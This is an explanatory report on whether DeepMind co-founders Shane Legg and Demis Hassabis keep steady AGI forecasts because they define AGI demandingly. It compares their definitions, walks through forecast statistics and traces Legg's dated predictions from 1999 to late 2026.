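# Do DeepMind's founders forecast AGI steadily because they define it demandingly?

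## The founders, the term AGI and the parts of a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the general cognitive ability of humans. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, each kept to much the same forecast for years. Legg predicted AGI around 2028 for about sixteen years, and Hassabis long said it was "five to ten years" away. Both also ask more of a system before calling it AGI than many of their competitors do, which may be one reason their forecasts stayed steady. In October and November 2026, however, both men moved their forecasts nearer.

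### The founders

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later, as Gizmodo recounts. Reports at the time put the price at $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

Hassabis was a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist before he looked for investors. In a conversation at Stanford's business school, he recalled his pitch: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). The second step has had at least one large success in AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis's idea of AGI reflects the same ambition, since it includes original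 scientific discovery.

Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of staff messages that Google published in August 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis also continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to hand over daily operations to have time for the larger questions. Nolan (2026) gave a less flattering account in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describing a restructuring that followed model delays and a run of senior departures. The two accounts are compatible. When Hassabis made his October 2026 forecast, he was advising on Google's models and was no longer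 responsible for delivering them, but as a senior Alphabet executive he was still hardly disinterested. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over in August and was still in charge at the end of November, when Mint reported on an interview with him in *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

Legg has stayed at the laboratory as its Chief AGI Scientist. He became interested in AGI in 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, according to IT之家's report on an October 2023 interview, *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Legg called it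 premature to declare that AGI had arrived, but that the institute's launch essay includes a forecast that the remaining gaps will close soon.

Suleyman later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. He still held that post in late November 2026, when Abhijith M B (2026) reported in *Really, really nervous* Suleyman's warning that AI capable of improving AI is dangerous. Of DeepMind's founders, only Legg and Hassabis have made forecasts that have long been steady.

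### The term AGI

Legg came up with the term AGI himself, as well as forecasting AGI's arrival. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, traces the first use of the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over nearly any phase of an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper when he came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin published the book under that title in 2007.

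In January 2026, by contrast, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that he first coined the term twenty years earlier. That would be about 2006, close to the book's publication and some five years after the date in the DeepMind paper. Both accounts come from interested parties, and Gubrud's paper predates both events, so Legg or Goertzel can claim at most to have reinvented the phrase.

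The wording of a definition matters more to forecasting than who gets credit for the term. Gubrud's definition compared a machine with the human brain. The 2007 book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. It made no comparison with humans, and the words "reasonable" and "variety" leave readers to decide the threshold. Both define AGI, but someone could argue that the AI systems of 2026 already meet much of the 2007 definition while falling well short of Gubrud's.

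Usage has not settled since. Burnell and colleagues note that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI, and Kavukcuoglu, whose laboratory's guiding ambition is AGI, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that no universally agreed definition exists. Each forecaster therefore has a bar, meaning what a system must be able to do before they call it AGI, and a forecast date means little to a reader who doesn't know the forecaster's bar.

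### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and the conditions under which it holds. Legg's December 2025 forecast, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, includes the first three. He gives a 50% chance that by 2028 there will be minimal AGI, his term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people typically do.

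The definition of AGI determines which event is being forecast. In the same interview, Legg put full AGI, his name for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition including its exceptional feats, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034. A headline that says only that Legg expects "AGI" in a certain year can quote his date correctly and still be several years out, because it omits whether he meant minimal or full AGI. For the same reason, a repeated date is evidence of a forecaster's view of progress only if the event has stayed the same. In this report, a fixed-definition forecast is one repeated over time for an event whose wording does not change.

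Reporters blur the dates in forecasts. "By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The Chinese report of Legg's 2023 interview gives the date for his 50% forecast as 2028 in one paragraph and the end of the decade in another. A two-year difference hardly mattered in 2011, when Legg published the forecast on his blog, but it matters a good deal now. The Russian business outlet Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Read literally, that leaves about thirteen months. If he meant by the end of 2028, it leaves about twenty-five, which makes the claim much less startling.

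That revision also shows that a forecast can move earlier while its stated date stays the same. The median, or 50% date, is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If Legg once gave AGI a 50% chance by a certain day and now gives it 65% by the same day, his 50% date has moved earlier.

The probability in a forecast also determines what would prove it wrong. Legg said in 2023 that he found AGI by the end of the decade entirely plausible, and that he would not be surprised if it had not arrived. He was describing an even chance, which no single outcome can refute. To test such a forecaster, a critic has to either score many forecasts or examine whether the probability changed sensibly as evidence came in.

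Speakers leave out a forecast's conditions more often than its other parts. Legg stated one in the 2023 interview, when he said that AGI could arrive within decades so long as nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. If the condition fails, nobody can score the forecast. In late 2026, the most important unstated condition is probably the pace of the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for developers to slow their releases of the most advanced models, and Legg described the idea as "worth considering". A date that assumes no slowdown could differ by years from one that allows for it, and a listener who hears only "2028" cannot tell which the speaker means.

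### Mode, median and mean

A forecaster who spreads probability over many years can sum up the spread with any of three numbers. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the 50% date. The mean, which statisticians also call the expected value, is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a forecaster allows only five possible years of arrival:

| Year of arrival | Probability of that year | Probability of arrival by then |
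|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2030 | 25% | 55% |
| 2033 | 20% | 75% |
| 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| 2060 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, because no other year has a higher probability. The median is 2030, the first year by which the running total passes 50%. For the mean, multiply each year by its probability and add the results:

0.30 × 2028 + 0.25 × 2030 + 0.20 × 2033 + 0.15 × 2040 + 0.10 × 2060 = 2034.5

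A person can therefore truthfully answer "2028", "2030" or "the middle of 2034" when asked when AGI will come, without changing their beliefs.

The gap arises because the spread has a long tail on the late side. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late, and very late years pull the mean later. Moving the last 10% from 2060 to 2100 raises the mean by four years, to 2038.5, but doesn't change the mode or the median. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, the mean is undefined because "never" has no date to average, but the median is still 2030. This makes the median the safest of the three to compare between people.

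Legg's own forecast shows the ambiguity. Aigazine briefly describes a chart he made in 2009, in which his most likely year for AGI is in the mid-2020s, his expected value is near 2028, and the cumulative probability passes 50% by the late 2020s. On that account 2028 was originally a mean, but in the 2023 interview it was the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, which is a median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median usually falls between the mode and the mean. The median and mean were therefore probably within a year or two of each other, and the change doesn't necessarily mean that Legg changed his mind. But a listener who took 2028 as his most likely year would have been wrong in either case.

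### Calendar dates and rolling windows

Legg gives a calendar year for AGI, while Hassabis has mostly said it is "five to ten years" away. His forecast is a rolling window, meaning that it is stated as years from now, so the dates it implies move later each time he repeats it. Saying "five to ten years" in 2020 implies 2025 to 2030, and repeating it in 2025 implies 2030 to 2035, so the forecast has slipped by five years.

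When a forecaster keeps the same calendar date, the time remaining shrinks. The year 2028 was about sixteen years away when Legg published his forecast for it at the end of 2011, and by December 2025 he was describing minimal AGI as roughly two years away. A forecaster can also look steady by always predicting AGI the same number of years ahead, although the predicted date then moves later.

Converting a forecast into implied dates is useful even when the window changes. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists what Hassabis said over less than a year: five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or possibly sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in an interview that *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* published in October. His implied dates went from roughly 2030–2035 to 2028–2029, so his forecast did move earlier, by about two years at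 the near end and six at the far end.

The change that made headlines in October was smaller. Hassabis went from "three to five years", which he had said earlier in 2026, to "two to three". If he gave the longer window in January, it implied January 2029 to January 2031, and the new one implies October 2028 to October 2029. The far end moved about fifteen months earlier, but the near end moved only about three, so most of the apparent drop from three years to two came from the passing of time. These dates are uncertain because, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) points out, other outlets attribute longer windows to him in the same months.

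Forecasts given as windows also tend to lack a probability. "Two to three years" might be the span in which Hassabis thinks AGI is most likely, a range around his median, or the earliest span he could defend. Exame (2026), which relayed the October forecast to Brazilian readers, gives both the old window and the new one without odds. Legg's forecast therefore includes an event, a year and a probability, while Hassabis's includes only an event and a length of time until it.

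There are three ways to read the long record. The first is that Legg and Hassabis kept their dates steady because their definition of AGI was fixed and demanding, so impressive systems that fell short of it gave them little reason to revise. The second, more sceptical reading is that the steadiness is mostly apparent, and owes more to rolling forecast windows, loose reporting and shifts in what each man meant by AGI than to settled judgment. The third is that comparing their forecasts with those of rival companies is invalid, because people who define AGI differently are forecasting different events.

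## What Legg and Hassabis each require of AGI

Constantin reports that Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, in their essay introducing the DeepMind Institute, define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They don't specify in that definition whose brain they mean. In interviews, Legg has meant a typical person's, while Hassabis has included whatever the best human minds have achieved. A system could therefore count as AGI for Legg and still be years short of it for Hassabis.

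### Legg's bar: what people typically do

In October 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that an AGI must be able to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". He used almost the same words two years later when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), where he called this threshold minimal AGI.

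The word "cognitive" in Legg's definition excludes physical skills, so a system could meet it without being able to do a plumber's work. Legg told Fry that even if AI's purely cognitive abilities develop quickly, he doesn't expect robots to be able to do that work at that point, and that they would then need a good while longer to compete with a human plumber on price.

The word "typically" determines how demanding Legg's definition is. Legg argues that if the standard were lower, a system could meet it while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, and that if it were much higher, many people would fail it, even though we credit people with general intelligence.

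Legg also allows no gaps. One ordinary cognitive task that a system can't manage is enough to disqualify it, however well it does elsewhere. Write s(t) for the system's performance on a task t, and m(t) for a typical person's performance on the same task. Minimal AGI then requires:

s(t) ≥ m(t) for every cognitive task t that people typically do

Legg's definition doesn't average across tasks, so a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. In December 2025 he told Fry that AI systems spoke some 150 languages and knew things about the suburb where he grew up in New Zealand. But when a picture contained two cars, they could struggle to work out that the one that looked smaller was actually bigger and further away. They also had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, and they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people must in a new job.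 Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of these weaknesses, although he expected a long tail of them.

Nobody can list everything people can do, so Legg's practical standard is that a system passes a broad set of tests and a determined search then finds no failures.

Legg first tried to define intelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis, using a purely mathematical measure that didn't start from human beings. It scored an agent by how well it performed across a vast range of possible environments and gave simpler environments more weight. The measure of simplicity was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit of program halved the weight.

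However, the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine the shortest description of a maze takes 3 bits and that of a card game takes 5. The maze then has a weight of 1/8 and the card game 1/32, so an agent good at mazes and bad at cards beats an agent with the opposite talents. On another machine the lengths, and therefore the ranking, could be reversed. Legg told Patel that no single machine is the correct one. The measure is also not computable.

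Legg therefore came to treat human intelligence, in the kind of environment humans live in, as the natural reference point. We know that it exists, roughly what it consists of, and how much it has changed the world. This is a reasonable choice, though the mathematics doesn't require it. Choosing humans also leaves open which humans to use. Legg needs a separate argument about typical people to settle that, and Hassabis disagrees with him at this step.

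### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg thinks of AGI as a scale, with minimal AGI at its lowest level. Full AGI must match or exceed the best performance any human has managed on each task, and the tasks expand to include exceptional feats that most people never attempt, such as developing new theories in physics or creating great symphonies and literature.

Legg separates the two levels because researchers could achieve ordinary cognition without having found everything they need for extraordinary cognition. He told Fry that the typical person isn't going to be a Mozart or an Einstein.

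Whether a system counts as minimal AGI depends on its weakest ability, so a system that just qualified would be far ahead of most people at many other things. Legg told Fry that as AI's weaknesses disappear, it will also reach professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics. To reach full AGI, the system would then have to match the best humans at whatever they could still do better.

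The Decoder reports that Legg allows three to six years for this. That is a guess without a probability, but it allows a rough comparison with Hassabis. Full AGI is the level closer to what Hassabis means by "AGI", and in December 2025 Legg's dates for it fell inside the range that Hassabis's window implied. The two men gave different headline dates for "AGI" but broadly agreed about what would happen.

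By October 2026 the reverse was true. Hassabis had moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029. In September Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Their headline dates now nearly matched, but if Legg's gap of three to six years still held, Hassabis expected the harder event several years sooner than Legg did. Legg's later move to 65% narrows this difference but does not obviously remove it.

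The scale's top level is artificial superintelligence. Legg told Fry that he had tried several times to define it and that every attempt had significant problems. He uses the term loosely to mean a system that is as general as AGI and far more capable than any human could be.

He expects it for physical reasons. A brain weighs a few pounds, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at around 30 metres per second on channels that operate at 100 or 200 hertz. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds, use 200 megawatts, and send signals at close to the speed of light on channels that run at 10 billion hertz. Each of these figures is between a million and a hundred million times the brain's. The differences make it hard to believe that the brain is the upper limit of what is possible, but they don't show how to turn the extra hardware into better thinking, so they are little help in predicting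 dates.

### Legg's complaint about high bars

In 2023 Legg defended the typical-person bar more sharply on Twitter. He wrote that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on "virtually all" ordinary cognitive tasks, and that this was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted a bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he thought just showed how much progress the field had made. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted and disputed these remarks the same year.

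There was little need to ask whether AGI should match Einstein while machines failed at most of what ordinary people can do. The question becomes pressing only when systems approach the ability of a typical person, and a critic who raises the bar then may be avoiding a concession. But some people set a high bar earlier. Hassabis has said that he always treated the invention of new scientific ideas as a benchmark for AGI, one that most humans would certainly fail.

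Marcus replied that the typical human is the wrong standard for a machine. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, and nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at this than the average person. He wanted AGI to be at least as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, and he accused Legg of quietly lowering his own definition.

Marcus also listed things that machines of the time couldn't do, such as handling unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a film they had just watched, and learning the rules of chess from a short explanation. These examples count against Legg's optimism about timing but not against his bar, because typical people can do all of these things and a system that couldn't would fail Legg's test too. The calculator is a better objection to the bar. Read literally, Legg's bar allows a machine to make mistakes as often as an ordinary person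 does, which may be acceptable in conversation but isn't in accounting or medicine.

The objection is weaker against the account Legg gave Fry two years later, in which he expected systems to become much more reliable on the way to minimal AGI. By then he also had a separate category, full AGI, for the high bar that most humans would fail.

### Hassabis's bar: everything humans can do

Hassabis gave his fullest definition at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, found AGI under-defined and wished everyone could agree that the industry had already passed it. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and defined it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans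 can, "and I mean all".

Hassabis said AGI would need the potential for the highest levels of human creativity, such as producing a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art like those Picasso or Mozart created. It would need this potential in every domain. He also included physical intelligence, giving the elite athletes at Davos as an example, and said robotics was still a long way off.

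Kantrowitz suggested that most people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things. Such people are rare, but the human brain makes them possible. He reserves superintelligence for what no human brain could do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. He and Legg therefore set the threshold for superintelligence at about the same level, but they disagree about how much a system below that threshold must be able to do to count as AGI.

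It's less clear whether Hassabis still requires physical skill. Mint's October 2026 profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, which carried his shorter forecast, describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. That definition doesn't mention physical skill. If he still requires robots that move like athletes, "two to three years" is a very bold forecast. If he has dropped that requirement, the easier definition could explain some of the change in his date. A journalist's summary of one interview is too little evidence to tell which is true.

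Hassabis also complains that current systems are inconsistent. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of one of his interviews, he calls today's models "jagged intelligences" because they perform at PhD level in some areas and are flawed in others. Tom's Guide reports that the failings he still named in April 2026 included models solving a difficult mathematics problem and then making a basic logical mistake. Legg's ban on gaps is much the same requirement, although Legg measures the gaps against an ordinary person.

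Another requirement is continual learning. At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis said that developers train their systems and then essentially freeze them before release, according to Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*. He wants systems that keep learning from experience and adapt to the tasks people give them. A model can look up a fact on the web and use it in its answer, but this doesn't change its underlying network, so it has to look the fact up again next time.

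DeepMind has solved a version of this in games, where its program AlphaZero learned from scratch by playing. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that games are far easier than the real world and that nobody had yet worked out how to do it with large general models. He calls learning almost a defining feature of AGI, and by "general" he means able to learn new knowledge in any domain. He does not insist on a particular method, and would accept a hybrid that combines neural networks with other methods, as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, did.

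Memory is closely related. A model's context window is the amount of material it can take into account at once, and developers have mostly dealt with forgetting by making the window longer. In Aperture's *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of Hassabis's interviews that spring, he compares this to a repair with sticky tape. A window of a million tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input, covers only about 20 minutes of live video, so a 16-hour waking day would need about 48 million.

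People manage with much less, because the brain keeps what is important and discards the rest. Hassabis wrote his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that handles new memories, and he wants a comparable mechanism in machines. Legg had pointed out the same gap to Patel in 2023. He compared the context window to working memory and the trained network to the slow learning of the cortex, but said the models had nothing in between like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name today and remember it tomorrow.

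Hassabis illustrates long-term planning with a university degree, which a student spends four years on in order to have a better job ten years later. People make plans like this without much effort, while current systems can plan only over short periods. He thinks the remedy involves world models, which are internal models of how things behave and what actions cause. He sees Google's video generator as an early sign of one, because it can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene and so must have learned some intuitive physics, even if not fully accurately. A robot with a good world model could imagine many courses of action before choosing one.

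The last requirement, invention, separates Hassabis most clearly from Legg. In January 2025 Hassabis observed that AI could play Go at world-champion level, and asked, "could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether one could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, which is the idea behind the Einstein test.

DeepMind's AlphaGo illustrates the difference. In 2016 it beat a top-ranked Go player with the help of Move 37, which almost no human would have considered. Legg told Patel that the program found the move by searching through unlikely but plausible ones, and that real creativity requires that kind of search. Move 37 was creative by most standards, but people had invented the game, including its rules and winning condition.

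Hassabis makes the same distinction in mathematics, between proving a conjecture and thinking of one worth proving. He told Kantrowitz that solving any number of the problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős would still be far from true invention. Even AlphaFold didn't qualify, since biologists had posed the problem it solved.

Later results have severely tested this distinction. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, and proving it is a far greater feat than anything Hassabis was dismissing in January. By his standard, though, AGI would have to match what Bernhard Riemann did in proposing the hypothesis. VentureBeat also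 reports a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which comes closer to what Hassabis asks for. But it is only a candidate, and human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The November results are much stronger evidence that AI can help prove conjectures than that it can invent new ideas of this kind.

### The missing breakthroughs

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, probably in continual learning, memory, or long-term reasoning and planning. He meant advances as large as the transformer, the network design on which today's language models depend. He allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but leaned towards thinking it wouldn't be.

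By the spring, according to Aperture, he put the odds that AGI would need such breakthroughs at 50/50, which would make him slightly more confident in existing methods than he was in January. He has consistently said that large models will be a key component of AGI.

Legg's view is fairly similar in substance. He sees no fundamental blockers, but he doesn't think bigger models alone will be enough. For continual learning, he suggested to Fry that a system could store new information separately and gradually train it into the main network, which would take changes to both algorithms and architecture. Both founders expect new engineering, though Hassabis is readier to call it a breakthrough.

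Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, argued that Hassabis's list contains too many unsolved problems, several of them decades old, to fit well with a forecast of only a few years. Bouchard suggested asking people to forecast each missing capability separately: continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and the generation of creative ideas. Most people would probably then give later dates for AGI.

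The arithmetic partly supports Bouchard. On Hassabis's definition, AGI arrives only when the last of the five does. If each has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain year, independently of the others, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an even chance of having all five, each would need a chance of about 87%.

But the five surely aren't independent. Better memory should help with planning, and a good world model should help with reasoning. If a single advance produced them all, the chance of getting all five would be 80%. So Hassabis can coherently forecast AGI soon if he thinks one or two breakthroughs would produce most of the five, but that forecast is much harder to defend if he thinks each needs its own.

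### The two bars side by side

The table compares the definitions on five dimensions. It uses Legg's definition of minimal AGI, because that is the event he has put a probability on, and Hassabis's definition from January 2026.

| Dimension | Legg's minimal AGI | Hassabis's AGI | Would a typical person meet Hassabis's requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | As good as a typical person | As good as the greatest scientists and artists | No |
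| Breadth | Every cognitive task people typically do, with no body required | Every human cognitive capability, plus physical intelligence | No |
| Reliability | No failures that would be surprising in a person | Consistent performance across all domains | Mostly |
| Novelty | No new theories or art forms required | New conjectures, theories and genres of art | No |
| Learning | Picks up new skills over time, as a new employee does | Keeps learning after release and remembers what matters | Yes |

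Ordinary people have most of the capabilities that Hassabis says are missing. They learn throughout their lives, remember what matters to them and plan years ahead. Their abilities are uneven too, as Legg pointed out to Fry, since some are good at languages and others at music, but they rarely solve an advanced problem and then fail an elementary one of the same kind. On these requirements, Hassabis asks for little more than Legg does, and a system that lacked these capabilities would probably meet neither definition.

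A typical person would not meet Hassabis's standard for invention. Almost nobody has produced a theory like general relativity or founded a genre of art, and very few people could compete with elite athletes. Even Einstein would fail on breadth, since he couldn't paint like Picasso or compete in elite sport. If AGI has to perform at the highest level in every domain, no human has ever had general intelligence in Hassabis's sense.

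Hassabis answers that he is measuring the brain's architecture, not any individual. He told Kantrowitz that a system must be one that "can potentially do that across all these domains". If potential is enough, a typical person arguably passes, because they have the same kind of brain as Einstein, and a machine could pass before it had made any great discovery. If a machine must actually make such discoveries, his bar is well above Legg's, and may also be above Legg's full AGI, because Legg doesn't require a body.

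## The dates they have given since 1999

### Legg: from 2025 to 2028

Legg's forecast is older than DeepMind. At the end of 2009, he wrote on his blog that for the past ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 (Legg, 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*). He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

In his next annual post, Legg named 1999, ten years before 2009, as the starting year of his forecast. But in 2023 he told Patel that he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book. TIME's profile of him that year reports that he made the forecast more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had not yet changed his mind. But the profile gives the forecast as a 50% chance by 2028, whereas in 2009 he wrote that his long-held year was 2025. Every account of how the forecast began comes from Legg himself, years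 afterwards.

The table lists his dated forecasts. Where he gave only a most likely year and an average, the implied date is calculated in the text below.

| Day | Words for the event | Date or window | Probability | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, as Legg recalled it in 2009 | "roughly human level AGI" | 2025 | None given | 2025 |
| End of December 2009 | "roughly human level AGI" | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, range 2018–2036 | 90% for the range | 50% date about 2027 |
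| 2011, interview | "human-level machine intelligence" (the interviewer's phrase) | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 50% date 2028 |
| 31 December 2011 | "human level AGI" | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 | A spread over all years | 50% date about 2027 |
| 26 October 2023 | "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do" | By 2028 | 50% | End of 2028 |
| 11 December 2025 | "minimal AGI" | By 2028 | 50% | End of 2028 |
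| 11 December 2025 | "full AGI" | Three to six years after minimal AGI | None given | 2031–2034 |
| September 2026 | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% | End of 2028 |
| Late November 2026 | AGI | Before 2028 | 65% | 50% date between April and July 2028 |

Legg changed his headline year in 2009 because he had replaced a single year with a probability distribution, and the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average to 2028. He said he had become more systematic during the year, not more pessimistic.

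One commenter, Carl Shulman, thought the range from 2018 to 2036 was far too narrow for 90% confidence, unless Legg could explain why other well-informed people disagreed with him. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and computing trends. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. When Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who disagreed very strongly, Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right."

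Legg chose the 2020s because of Kurzweil's book. He told Patel it had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades, making any algorithm that could use them more and more valuable. If those trends held, researchers would be able to train models in the 2020s on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He saw this as a first step that would eventually unlock AGI, and by October 2023 he thought the field had taken it.

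In the 2009 post he also gave dates for some of the steps towards AGI. He expected supercomputers to reach about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second by 2020 and 10<sup>20</sup> before 2030, so he thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and that finding the right algorithms would be harder. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce systems able to fill the role of the cortex, which he considered the hardest part of the brain to understand.

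### Two forecasts in 2011

In the 2011 email interview for a blogging site, the interviewer asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On 31 December that year he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, subject to the condition about nuclear war that Patel read back to him in 2023.

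In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Very short waits are unlikely, the probability rises to a peak, and a long tail stretches out on the late side. The three averages of any log-normal distribution have a fixed relationship:

median = ∛(mean² × mode)

Counting from the end of 2011, Legg's mean was 16 years away and his mode 13, so:

median = ∛(16² × 13) = ∛3328 ≈ 14.9 years

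That puts his 50% date at about the start of 2027, and the same distribution reaches 90% after about 24 years, in 2036. Starting the distribution at the end of 2009 instead gives almost the same 50% and 90% dates. The shortest span containing 90% of the probability then runs from 2018 to about 2037, very close to the range Legg published in 2009. The December 2011 forecast therefore does look unchanged from 2009.

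Legg's interview answers don't fit it so well. They put the 50% date about a year later, which is well within the rounding, but the 90% date fourteen years later, in 2050. His median forecast was stable across 2011, but his forecast for a late arrival differed between the two statements.

In the December post he added a nearer milestone, an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years (by the end of 2019). This would be a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. Gato, a single DeepMind model that handled images, video games and actions, fits part of that description, but DeepMind did not publish it until 2022.

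### Legg's forecast since 2023

*Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) dates the interview with Patel to 26 October 2023. Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and joked that someone was sure to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. The joke implies that "by 2028" means by the end of that year.

Losey and TIME retold Legg's forecast with more demanding definitions of AGI than his. Legg had told Patel that AGI must do what people can typically do. Losey described AGI as machine intelligence "equal in every respect to human intelligence", and TIME described it as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Losey's title also calls AGI "likely" by 2028, although Legg had given only an even chance.

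TIME also reports that Legg put a 70% chance on researchers solving, by 2028, the problem of making powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. In 2023 he was thus more confident that they would solve this problem by 2028 than that AGI would exist by then.

In December 2025, Fry asked Legg whether he still gave 50-50 odds of AGI by 2028. According to Google DeepMind's transcript, Legg said yes, and that anyone could see the forecast on his blog from 2009. In that post, however, 2028 is the average of his distribution, and the 50% date is a year or so earlier. He also said in the interview that minimal AGI could take one year or five, and that his guess was about two. That gives a range from December 2026 to December 2030, with his guess falling around the end of 2027.

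He also expected full AGI within a decade, or by the end of 2035, slightly later than the 2031–2034 implied by his gap of three to six years. He recalled telling the heads of leading British universities that AGI would arrive in ten years. He gave no odds in that retelling and did not say which level he meant, but the date fits full AGI better than minimal AGI.

Legg was still giving 50% in September 2026. Inc. Russia reported his rise to 65% in late November alongside that month's run of scientific results achieved with AI, and cautioned that independent researchers had yet to check many of them. He was probably forecasting the same event as in September, but the report refers to "AGI" rather than "minimal AGI", so this isn't certain.

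The report's "before 2028" is probably a rendering of Legg's usual "by 2028", which by his own joke left about 25 months. To find the new 50% date, suppose that AGI, if it hasn't yet arrived, is equally likely to arrive in each remaining month. A 65% chance over 25 months then gives an even chance after:

25 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.35 ≈ 16.5 months

That is the middle of April 2028. If Legg instead spreads the 65% evenly over the 25 months, the 50% date is early July. Either way, his 50% date moved earlier by six to eight months.

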